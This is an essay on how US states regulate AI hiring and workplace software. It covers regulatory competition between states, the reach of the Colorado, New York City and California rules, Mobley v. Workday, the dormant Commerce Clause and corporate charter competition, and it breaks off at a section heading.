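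The forecast for workplace tools still hasn't had a proper test. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, before its main duties for hiring software applied. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the delay only gave the EU more time.

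The early signs are mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the language of the EU's 2018 privacy law in their policies, but that only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about hiring software, since privacy policies are an odd place to look for the AI Act's effects on hiring and the relevant duties hadn't begun. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) addresses de jure spread, in which other governments adopt similar laws. It describes the act as influencing lawmakers in developing countries much as the privacy law did, but notes critics' doubts about whether those countries can enforce such rules.

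Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast partly on the EU being strict and moving first, and the delay counts against that part. A firm has little reason to rebuild its software around a rule that the legislature may postpone again, and Colorado's employers could draw the same lesson from their state replacing its first AI act.

California's 2018 law on disclosing bots offered an earlier chance to measure the effect. It applies to large websites and apps, and some commentators expected companies to follow it nationwide. Siegmann and Anderljung looked for an evaluation of the law in 2022 and found none.

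### Who should get to decide

Labor advocates have reason to welcome the effect, because a campaign that wins in Sacramento could improve how employers use software to manage warehouse workers in states where no such bill would pass. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) express a similar hope in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which does not cover labor. They think California can set "a trailblazing example with worldwide impact" for the most advanced AI models.

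Workers gain less, though, when a strict rule spreads through employers' voluntary choices than when their own state enacts it. If an employer extends California's human review to a worker in Nevada, she has no legal right to it. The employer can stop next month, and she can't complain to California's Labor Commissioner.

Critics object to this reach. *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that California can effectively make federal policy because many companies find it easier to follow its rules everywhere than to juggle several standards. Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, testified at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He says states cannot serve as laboratories if one or two large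 ones set the baseline for all. On this argument, a state that wants to try lighter regulation never sees the result, because national firms follow California's rules anyway.

The democratic complaint is serious where a firm can't make separate versions of a product for different states. Texans don't elect California's legislature, and Texas can't cancel out a Californian testing rule by passing a laxer one. But Texas keeps its own law, and an employer that hires only Texans may be able to buy a tool built for that law. How much Texans lose depends on how many firms choose to follow the strictest rules everywhere, and for duties such as human review the arithmetic suggests that many won't.

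Thierer also warns of a patchwork of conflicting state laws, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that California will set the rule for everyone. If firms apply California's rule nationwide, they largely avoid the patchwork. Both complaints can be true only if they concern different duties, or if a firm has to combine several states' requirements.

His proposed remedy fits the economics better. He wants Congress to override state requirements for audits and impact assessments of AI systems but let states keep their general laws against harmful uses. Audits and assessments are mostly fixed costs attached to the tool, so these requirements are the most likely to affect other states. California's requirement of a human check before a dismissal applies to one employer's treatment of one worker, so it is much less likely to affect workers in Texas.

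## The case that competition between states improves the rules

Some economists and lawyers welcome differences between state laws, and don't mind if firms move because of them. Residents of different states may want different things, and nobody yet knows which rules for workplace AI do much good. If employers leave California because of its dismissal rule, or workers prefer the state because of it, legislators learn something about the rule's burden on employers and its value to workers.

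### Sorting by moving

Economists in the 1950s saw no way for a market to supply the right amount of public goods such as parks and policing, because people have a reason to understate how much they want and let others pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want from local government when they choose where to live. A family that cares about schools picks a suburb that spends heavily on them, while a golfer might pick one with a municipal course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person can get to the services and taxes they prefer. Similarly, people who want a human check before dismissal could work in California, and people who would rather have more job openings could work in Texas.

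Tiebout's argument depends on strong assumptions. He assumed that people move freely, know how towns differ and have many to choose from, and that no town's services help or harm people in other towns. He also assumed that each town has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and that jobs don't restrict where people live because everyone lives on dividends. That last assumption fits workplace rules poorly, because it leaves out jobs.

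Tiebout thought his argument applied "with less force" to states than to towns, and less well the more it cost people to move. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, worked out a rigorous version and found that it held only under very special assumptions, which made the public goods essentially private. Without them, the outcome could be inefficient, or there might be no stable outcome.

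### When competing for business gives efficient rules

Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, studied competition for businesses instead of residents, which is closer to the dispute about AI. In their model, each government sets a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality. More capital raises local wages, so residents must weigh wages against cleaner air. If the workers in each place are alike and the majority decides, governments choose a net tax of zero, so businesses pay only for the public services they use. Governments also tighten the standard until slightly cleaner air would cost as much as residents are willing to pay for it. Both choices are best for the country as a whole.

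The case for competition depends heavily on the zero tax. Suppose a notice rule is worth $1.2 million a year to a state's residents, and dropping it would cut employers' costs and so raise residents' wages by $1 million. The state keeps the rule. Now suppose that dropping it would also bring in businesses that pay $500,000 more in tax than their public services cost. The state would gain $1.5 million, so it drops the rule. But other states have lost that extra tax, so the country as a whole gains only $1 million from dropping a rule worth $1.2 million.

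A state that subsidizes new businesses has the opposite problem. Each one costs it money, so it may keep a rule that it should drop. Economists disagree about whether states tax or subsidize capital on balance, so the model alone doesn't show whether real states will be too lax or too strict.

The assumption that workers are alike fits AI badly. A résumé-scoring tool's mistakes may mostly hurt older applicants or people with disabilities, while most residents benefit from any rise in wages. A majority could then vote for a lax rule even if the minority loses more than everyone else gains.

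### Revesz's argument against federal minimums

In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz used this model to attack the idea that a race to the bottom justifies federal environmental standards. Revesz (1997) restated the argument in a reply to critics, *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*. He starts by presuming that states should decide, because preferences, benefits and costs all vary by region. He then argues that states competing for industry are selling a good, the right to locate there, and that competition to sell goods is usually beneficial.

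Revesz accepts that strategic behavior can make states too lax, for example when a firm is powerful enough to extract concessions. But a state with that much bargaining power can be too strict, which would call for a federal maximum. He also doubts that federal minimums would help much, because states that could no longer compete on pollution rules would compete on other rules or on taxes. This argument is weaker for workplace AI if few firms would move to avoid a notice or audit requirement, because there would be little competitive pressure to shift onto other rules or taxes.

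He has a better answer to the worry that employers have more political influence than job applicants. Employers lobby Congress too, so anyone who wants a federal rule has to show that Congress would do better than the states.

Revesz accepts federal rules for harms that cross state lines, and he cites civil rights law as a case where there were good reasons to override regional preferences. He also thinks a uniform national standard can make sense for mass-produced goods, but less so for how they are made. By that reasoning, Congress has a better case for standardizing tests of hiring software than for standardizing how employers dismiss people. Federal discrimination law already sets a minimum in every state, so states compete mostly over additional duties such as notice, explanation and human review. That makes Revesz's argument safer to apply here than it would be if states could also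 compete by permitting discrimination.

### States as laboratories

Justice Brandeis popularized the idea that a state can serve as a laboratory, trying a policy without risk to the rest of the country, a year before he described states racing toward laxity. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* argues for letting states regulate AI, without presuming that they will get it right. He argues that Americans are nowhere near agreeing on what AI policy should aim for, and that state regulation leaves room for dissent and for changing course.

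The different rules for workplace AI could serve as useful experiments. Researchers could check whether applicants in Illinois act on the notices they receive, whether New York City's audits lead vendors to fix their tools, and how often human reviewers in Colorado reverse a decision. In Texas, where the state's AI law prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, they could look for harms that another state's rule would have caught. The rules also start on different dates, so researchers can track employers before and after a rule takes effect and compare them with similar employers in states that don't have such a rule yet.

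However, legislators wrote these rules to protect people, not to run a study. A researcher needs to know whom the software rejected, what the reviewer changed and how the same employer behaves elsewhere. California requires employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, which could help, but that data isn't necessarily public.

### What the sandboxes have tested

Utah and Texas have set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision while the state relaxes some of the usual rules. These programs are meant to produce evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains that each Utah agreement specifies the rule being adjusted, the limits on the test, the safeguards and what the company must report. A test can last 12 months and can be extended twice, by 12 months each time. The state's AI office audits the tests and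 promises to publish what it finds. Utah law also requires the office to report on participation and outcomes every year.

Utah has used its sandbox for health care. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists the first three agreements: ElizaChat's mental-health app for teenagers, Dentacor's tool for diagnosing dental conditions, and Doctronic's software for renewing prescriptions. In October 2026 the state announced outside evaluators and more pilots, including acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names Legion, Nolla and August AI as participants with Doctronic. None of these pilots tests software for hiring, scheduling or dismissing workers.

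Doctronic's pilot has produced the most detailed results. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the software can renew 191 common drugs, and in the current phase a licensed physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the software declined to renew, physicians considered it too cautious in 31% of cases.

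These figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement between the software and physicians doesn't by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. The objection matters because Doctronic plans to check only 10% of cases in the next phase. Utah's medical licensing board said it learned of the pilot only after it was live, and in April 2026 it called for an immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going, set up a working group with the board and began an independent review. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which analyzes whether the software should need access to patients' existing health records.

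Texas is further behind. Companies there can test AI for up to 36 months if they file quarterly reports on its performance, risks and benefits, according to the law firm Ogletree. The state's technology department runs the program in consultation with a new AI council, but appointments to the council were still pending when Government Technology published *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six projects in that article belong to a separate sandbox for government agencies.

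An employment sandbox could copy Utah's method, for example by waiving a human-review duty for one employer while outside evaluators check a sample of decisions. It would still need a comparison group, because companies that volunteer for sandboxes may have better products than those that don't.

### Where the premises are weak

An employer can easily advertise its next remote job in another state, but few workers would move to another state to get a notice about résumé software. Because employers are more likely than workers to leave or come in response to a rule, legislators will learn more from these moves about its costs than about its benefits.

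Defenders reply that competition can work without everyone moving. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everybody. This is plausible for schools and property taxes, which people look up before buying a house, but much less so for rules on hiring software.

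Voters can also compare their state with its neighbors and change the government without moving. In November 2026, Texans elected a governor and an attorney general who had promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The election may have had nothing to do with AI, but a firm that chooses a state for its light rules can't count on those rules lasting.

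Workers also can't compare AI practices they can't see, and even state officials may not know how often hiring software makes mistakes. Swire points out that the economic models assume officials can weigh costs and benefits perfectly, immediately and for free. Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and supporters of competition have good reason to want it in every state, because a state that drops its notice rule also loses some of the evidence that would show whether dropping it was a mistake.

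Effects across state lines are a different problem. If a Texas employer's software wrongly rejects Coloradans for remote jobs, Texas legislators have little reason to count the harm. Strict rules can also burden people in other states. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that a state shouldn't experiment on people who can't vote there. He notes that an AI lab can't train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rule affects everyone. He prefers private governance and sandboxes. His objection, like Thierer's, has less force against a rule requiring a human check before dismissal. The constitutional limits on a state's power to regulate beyond its borders are unsettled.

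States could handle some of these effects by agreement. Revesz thinks such agreements are hard to reach on air pollution, partly because states have no agreed starting point for who may pollute whom and the affected states differ from one source to the next. The laxest state would also have little reason to join a deal on how strict AI rules should be. A common format for audits and complaint data should be easier to agree on, since a state could adopt it without changing how strict its rules are.

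### Telling good competition from bad

The phrase "race to the bottom" implies both that competition makes rules laxer and that this is bad. Swire treats these as separate claims. He expects both to hold in environmental law, while on his reading Revesz expects laxer rules and welcomes them. Scholars of corporate law such as Ralph Winter and Roberta Romano make a similar case for competition over charters. Evidence that firms choose permissive states, or that those states relax their rules, therefore can't settle whether laxer rules are bad. Researchers would have to look at what happens afterward.

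| What to measure | If competition improves the rules | If states are racing to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and applicants in the permissive state | Better pay or more openings outweigh any worse decisions | Worse decisions outweigh any gains |
| Firms that arrive | Their software does as well in independent tests as other firms' | Their software does worse |
| Applicants once they learn about the software | Few withdraw or ask for more pay | Many do |
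| Legislators' response | They tighten or relax rules as evidence comes in | They relax rules when competitors do, whatever the evidence |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly residents, who can vote on the rule | Mostly people in other states |

No single row is decisive. For instance, applicants might accept a bad system because they need the job, so their staying doesn't prove it treats them well. States' responses to their competitors are the easiest to observe, but the record on pollution is mixed. In his 2007 study of enforcement, Konisky did not find the lopsided pattern that a race to the bottom would produce, but he and Woods later found it for surface mining and air pollution.

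We can learn little from a company's choice of state about whether competition is improving the rules or weakening them. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic went to Utah, which was willing to waive rules against AI handling prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder gave Utah's "most mature AI sandbox" as one reason. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona. If the independent review of the Utah pilot goes badly and the state tightens or ends the pilot, it will have learned from its experiment. If Utah instead keeps the waiver for fear of losing the company to Arizona, that would be evidence of a race to the bottom.

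## Which state's law applies to a hiring or management system

A firm can escape a strict rule by choosing a laxer state only if it can change the fact that makes the rule apply. It can change where it is chartered by filing papers, but if the rule depends on where the worker lives, it has to stop employing people who live in that state. People who expect a race to the bottom and people who expect strict rules to spread are therefore assuming that different facts decide which law applies. Most state AI rules so far depend on where the worker or the job is, which is hard to change, but a lawsuit against Workday could make the vendor's location count as well.

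### What each connecting factor costs to change

When the law depends on where an applicant lives, an employer can avoid a strict state's rules by turning away its residents, as some did when Colorado required pay information in advertisements for remote jobs. This shrinks the employer's applicant pool, which matters little for a routine job but a lot when the employer needs a rare specialist. Moving to another state doesn't always bring a worker under that state's law. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a former employee had moved to California, which bans most non-compete agreements. A federal appeals court still applied Massachusetts law to his agreement, according to Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026).

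Some jobs, such as hotel cleaning, can't move, while moving others means hiring and training someone in another state. For a fully remote job, the employer may only have to change which office the job is assigned to.

A rule that depended only on where the employer makes a decision would be easy to avoid. The employer wouldn't need to move its head office, which is slow and expensive, because a manager could approve a dismissal while visiting another state.

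A vendor has to relocate or replace engineers to develop its tool in another state. Its customers can switch to a vendor in another state without moving anyone, but they have to replace software that runs much of their hiring.

Reincorporating in another state is the cheapest change a company can make, but it does the least to change which state's AI law applies. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the chartering state's law governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers, not how the company treats job applicants. Colorado's act imposes duties on anyone "doing business in Colorado" who builds or uses a covered tool, regardless of where the company is chartered.

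### How Colorado and New York City define their reach

Colorado's SB 26-189 protects job applicants who live in the state and "any individual whose access to, eligibility for, or opportunity in Colorado is evaluated" by someone doing business there. It therefore covers a Coloradan who applies for a job in Texas as well as a Texan who applies for one in Denver. An employer that moves the Denver job to Dallas no longer has to give the notices Colorado requires to applicants from other states, but it still has to give them to Coloradans who apply.

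The clause lists "an employee, a job applicant who is a Colorado resident", so on a literal reading only applicants have to live in the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) applies the residence condition to employees too. That reading is more likely, because the literal one could cover a national retailer's cashiers in Florida. The clause also leaves unclear whether a remote job that someone could do from anywhere is an opportunity "in Colorado" when a Texan applies for it. The attorney general can clarify the act by rule.

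The act also does not define "doing business". The law firm Proskauer thinks no employer can assume it is exempt, even if it has no operations in Colorado, because anyone can apply through a website. This may go too far for a bakery in Maine that gets one application from Denver, but it is sensible advice for a company that hires nationally. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) tells employers to consider whether they can limit the act's requirements to the people it covers or should apply them across the country.

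New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring tools used "in the city". According to guidance from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, this includes tools used to fill a job at a New York office, even part time, or a fully remote job if "the location associated with it is an office in NYC". It also includes tools used by an employment agency located in the city. Covered employers need a bias audit before using a tool, but they only have to notify candidates who live in the city. The law therefore requires an audit but no notice when a New Jersey resident applies for a Manhattan job, and it requires neither when a Brooklyn resident applies directly to an office in Newark.

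New York City's rule for remote jobs is easier to avoid than Colorado's. An employer with offices in Manhattan and Newark might associate a remote job with Newark and skip the audit, even though the same person would do the same work from the same apartment. The law firm Cooley pointed out in *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023) that the city's guidance doesn't explain how an employer should decide which office a remote job belongs to.

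### How far California's laws reach

The reach of California's employment laws varies by statute. The state's courts presume that a statute applies only within California, then examine its text, purpose and history to decide which links to the state are enough for it to apply. The state's Supreme Court set out this method in *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020). For the law on wage statements, it asked whether the employee worked mainly in California or, if she did not work mainly in any one state, whether she was based there for work. The court did not treat her home address or the state where she paid taxes as decisive. Under *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), by contrast, a nonresident who works for a California company can claim California overtime for full days or weeks worked in the state.

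Courts consider different facts in discrimination claims. In *Campbell v. Arco Marine* (1996), a nonresident sued a California company for sexual harassment under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The court looked at where the harassment happened and whether anyone at the California headquarters had taken part in it or approved it. It did not decide whether the Act would apply if the participant in California were a software company.

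No court has yet decided how far SB 947 reaches, since its rule on dismissals doesn't take effect until July 2027. If courts follow the wage-statement approach, the act will cover an employee in Los Angeles whose managers are in Texas, but not one in Nevada whose managers are in Los Angeles.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in a California federal court, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools, and all of them had rejected him. Many of the rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, HR Dive reports, so he inferred that software had made them.

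Mobley had to explain why Workday, a vendor that wasn't hiring him, should answer for the rejections. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Akin, she found it plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, which lets people with similar claims opt in. Workday warned that hundreds of millions of people might qualify, but she replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

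Until November 2025, the claims rested on federal law, which applies wherever the applicant lives. That month, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On March 6, 2026, Lin dismissed the California claims of the plaintiffs who lived outside the state because the complaint contained no facts tying them to California, but she allowed them to amend the complaint. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing predicted that Workday's win wouldn't matter because the plaintiffs would add the missing facts.

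The new complaint alleged that Workday "designed, developed, maintained, and controlled" its tools from its California headquarters, and screened, scored and rejected the applicants from there. On May 27 Lin issued a tentative ruling for the plaintiffs. Swift (2026) reported in *Workday likely must face employment discrimination claims on AI tools* that the ruling drew on two California appeals court cases.

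At a June 15 hearing, Workday argued that employers outside California could fall under the state's rules just by using a California company's software, according to *Workday Argues California Law Should Not Apply in AI Hiring Case* (McCann, 2026). Judge Lin found the company's position "odd". Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of rulings in the case, quotes her as saying it would subject Workday to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world." If the applicant's state decides which law applies, a vendor with customers everywhere has to deal with every state's law.

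On June 22, Lin ruled that the California claims could proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday, acting from California, took a material part in the hiring decisions through its software. Workday replied that it couldn't be liable as an agent if the employers weren't liable under California law. Lin rejected this, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own actions. She also did not think she was extending California law beyond the state's borders, because the alleged wrong had happened in California.

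An earlier case against Workday shows why the place of the conduct mattered. Anthony Hill, one of the company's lawyers, worked from his home in Maryland and visited the California headquarters once. In March 2025, another judge of the same court dismissed most of his claims because he hadn't shown a connection between the alleged discrimination and California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Mostly Beats Former Employee’s Bias, Retaliation Lawsuit* (2025). An applicant in Ohio rejected by the software may therefore be able to use California law even though a Workday employee in Maryland could not.

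The June ruling came at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the claims could succeed. Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminated or rejected anyone. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If the evidence shows that employers made the decisions themselves, the link to California becomes much weaker. Some of that evidence may be hard to get. In late May a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias tests that Workday ran at its lawyers' direction, though not the underlying data on how the tools performed, as Epstein Becker Green explain.

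On July 6, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her earlier ruling on federal age discrimination law. A state court decision later that month matters more for the California claims.

### A later ruling on where a decision happens

In *Saberin v. Alation*, decided on July 30, a California appeals court considered claims by a man who worked from Utah for a California software company. Police in Florida had arrested him as he returned from a vacation, and the company fired him. Prosecutors later dropped the case. He sued under two California laws that restrict employers' use of arrest records.

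According to Mayer Brown, the court looked at who made the decision and where. Two executives had made it while both were in Illinois, although one of them normally worked from home in California. A human resources employee in California had given some input, but not enough to count as a real participant. The court held that the California laws did not apply. Neither the location of the company's headquarters nor a clause in one of his agreements choosing California law changed this. The court reasoned that by choosing California law, the parties had also chosen its presumption that its statutes do not apply outside the state.

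*Saberin* concerned different statutes, so it doesn't overturn Lin's ruling, and both courts asked who took part in the decision and where. But the later case gives Workday a possible argument. If an executive's trip to Illinois can take a decision out of California, a vendor might say that a rejection happened at a data center in another state. The plaintiffs could answer that people in California built the system and still control it. Courts will have to decide whether software makes a decision where its computers are or where its operators are. Moving the computers would cost a vendor far less than moving the operators.

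### Why the Workday ruling could push vendors both ways

If Lin's reading stands, California's discrimination law would spread without any employer choosing to adopt it. A vendor that runs one screening model from California would have to treat applicants in Ohio as California law requires. A separate version for Ohio wouldn't avoid this, because the vendor would run it from California too.

California's rules would spread less than Workday's argument suggests. Lin's reasoning concerns the vendor's own conduct, so an Ohio employer doesn't come under California law merely by buying the software. It also doesn't have to give its workers the human check that SB 947 requires, because that duty falls on employers, not vendors. The law might still affect customers through higher prices or changes to the tool.

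The same ruling would give vendors a reason to leave California, because a competitor that builds and runs its tool in Texas would not face California claims from Ohio applicants. Workday would need to move much more than its headquarters to get the same protection. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that the plaintiffs relied on where the company develops, trains and operates the tools, not just on where it has its headquarters.

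Suppose a vendor in California has 200 people working on its screening tool and would spend $50,000 to relocate or replace each of them. Leaving the state would cost $10 million, so the vendor would save money only if it expected to avoid more than that in claims under California law by applicants outside the state. Federal discrimination law would still apply to the tool everywhere, which limits the savings. A startup that hasn't hired its engineers yet can choose Austin without the expense of moving. The ruling is therefore more likely to influence where new vendors start than to drive out established ones.

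Colorado's act covers any vendor that does business in the state and sells a covered tool, wherever its engineers work, so it gives vendors no such reason to move. A Denver vendor that moved its engineers to Texas would have the same duties to its Colorado customers. But because the act's duties depend on doing business in Colorado, it wouldn't apply to an Ohio employer that uses a Denver-built tool but does no business in Colorado.

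### The constitutional limit

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Under this rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not favor local businesses over those from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Some courts have gone further and struck down laws for controlling business conducted wholly in other states.

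In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever farmers raised them. The Court upheld the law and rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. It also noted that farmers could meet California's standard on all their farms, set aside some of their production for California, or stop selling there. An employer has the same options under a strict AI rule: uniform compliance, split compliance and exclusion.

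The balancing test survived, though. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, count six justices who wanted to keep it and three who would have dropped it. Four justices, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, took the burden on pork producers more seriously than the majority did, citing a 9.2% increase in costs and effects on farmers in Indiana and North Carolina who might not sell in California.

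Perault and Ramaswamy wrote their analysis for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argue that small AI developers often lack the pork farmers' choices. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to use can't easily keep it out of New York, even if it forbids use there. A badly designed rule might also make the product worse, for example by diverting a small safety team from common faults to rare ones. They note that a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law in 2025 because it controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in sales outside the state. The ban on regulating other states' commerce therefore still limits some state laws, at least in that court.

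Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review that the ban on states regulating beyond their borders rests on several parts of the Constitution besides the Commerce Clause. He admits that scholars and judges disagree about its source, and that few accept the strongest version, which would forbid any state law with effects outside the state.

These arguments are much weaker against most workplace rules. An employer usually knows where an applicant lives and where the job is, so it can give Colorado's notice only to the people Colorado covers. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves accept that states may regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, including discrimination. Under the balancing test, a challenger would also have to show that a rule's costs clearly exceed its benefits to applicants. That would be difficult to show for a cheap notice, but easier for an expensive audit that rarely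 led a vendor to fix anything.

Rules on how a vendor trains or tests its model are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because making a separate version for each state may be impractical. They are also the rules most likely to spread nationwide through the California effect. A successful challenge would therefore remove the strict rules with the widest reach, but would probably leave in place local duties such as human review before a dismissal. xAI's suit against Colorado's original act includes a Commerce Clause claim, but the state replaced the act before the court ruled on the claim.

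### Four cases

The table assumes that each employer uses software that ranks applicants and that the ranking affects who gets the job.

| Case | Which rules apply | What would avoid the stricter state's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Colorado resident applies for a job in Texas | Colorado's act, if the employer does business there; Texas's AI law; federal discrimination law | Turning away Coloradans, ending business in Colorado or dropping the tool |
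| A Texan applies for a job in Colorado | Colorado's act, because the opportunity is there; federal discrimination law | Moving the job out of Colorado or dropping the tool |
| An Ohio applicant for an Ohio job meets a tool built and run in California | Federal and Ohio discrimination law; perhaps California discrimination law against the vendor | For the vendor, moving development and operation out of California |
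| An employer re-charters from Delaware to Texas | The same AI and employment rules as before | Nothing in the new charter helps |

In the first case, the employer can't use Texas's permissive law as a defense against Colorado's, because Texas's ban on intentional discrimination doesn't stop the employer from giving the notices and reviews that Colorado requires. A lax state's rule usually requires less, so it protects a firm only when the strict state's rule doesn't apply.

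## What corporate charters show about choosing the most permissive state

A company can choose which state's corporate law governs it without relocating, so the theory that firms choose the most permissive state should be most likely to hold for corporate charters. If firms mostly don't choose lax law even when it is easy to get, they are unlikely to move jobs to escape an AI rule.

Most large listed companies have stayed in Delaware, which is not the laxest state. Since 2024, a small group of companies, many with powerful founders, has left for Nevada or Texas, and Delaware has loosened its law in response.

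### How a charter moves

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that chartered a company determines, for example, whether shareholders can sue a director who approved a deal that enriched her, and whether they can read the minutes of the meeting where she approved it.

American courts first stated the doctrine in the 1860s, when most corporations operated in a single state, according to *Dormancy and Delaware*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. Companies then spread across many states with the railroads, and New Jersey began selling charters to any company that would pay. After New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, Delaware took its place. Today 67% of Fortune 500 companies have Delaware charters, though only one has its headquarters there.

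To move a company's charter to another state, the board proposes the move, shareholders approve it, and the company files papers with the states involved. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later*, a law firm's review of departures from Delaware, lists the main burdens and risks as preparing documents for the vote, possibly losing it, and possibly being sued over the board's stated reasons. Dell's shareholders approved a move from Delaware to Texas in June 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*). The company already had its headquarters in Texas.

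A company can choose which state's governance law it follows only because other states honor that choice, and some do so reluctantly. California and New York have tried to apply some of their own governance rules to companies that are based there but chartered elsewhere. In 2024, New York's highest court applied Scottish law to a shareholder dispute over a merger involving FanDuel, a betting company headquartered in New York but chartered in Scotland. But the court said that New York law could apply instead if the chartering place had only a minimal interest in a dispute and New York had a dominant one.

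Employee protections grew up outside the doctrine. *Dormancy and Delaware* cites a California court's statement that a wrongful termination claim "goes beyond internal governance."

### Whether managers or investors decide

In 1974, William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants charter fees writes laws that favor managers at shareholders' expense. He thought Delaware was leading a race to the bottom.

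Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law. Suppose founders own a company worth $1 billion and sell 40% of it to the public. Under a strict law, buyers pay $400 million. Under a lax law, buyers expect the founders to divert $50 million to themselves, so they value the company at $950 million and pay $380 million. When the founders take the $50 million, they gain $20 million, because the other $30 million would have been theirs anyway through their 60% stake. That gain just offsets the $20 million they lost on the sale, and they end up worse off if the lax law also makes the company less efficient.

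The argument fails if the founders sell the shares under the strict law and move the charter afterward. By then they have received the full $400 million, and they can still gain the $20 million. The other shareholders can vote against the move, but they will lose if the founders hold most of the votes. Barzuza (2012) also points out in *Market Segmentation* that shareholder approval doesn't really constrain some companies that change states after going public.

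Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, argued in 1985 that companies can trust Delaware because it needs their money. She wrote that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers." Delaware got 26.6% of its net revenue from charter taxes and similar fees on other businesses in the year that ended in June 2026, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Cary could have accepted Romano's argument and still objected that the customers Delaware has to please are managers.

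### How little most states compete

Cary and his critics both assumed that states compete for charters. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, examined what states charged and concluded that states other than Delaware made little effort to attract listed companies.

Forty-five states charged companies a tax based on the business they did in the state, a small flat fee, or both. Companies owed the tax on their local business wherever they were chartered, so a state could not collect more of it by attracting charters. The flat fee was at most $150 a year in every state but Pennsylvania, where it could reach $300. A state that charged $150 and attracted a thousand listed companies would have earned $150,000 a year from the fee. Kahan and Kamar thought that extra work for local lawyers also gave states only a weak incentive to attract charters.

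Other states could have changed their taxes to compete for Delaware's income from corporate charters, but they would have had to overcome its head start, and state politicians have goals besides revenue. Kahan and Kamar accept that states do compete in other areas of regulation when enough is at stake.

### Nevada's niche

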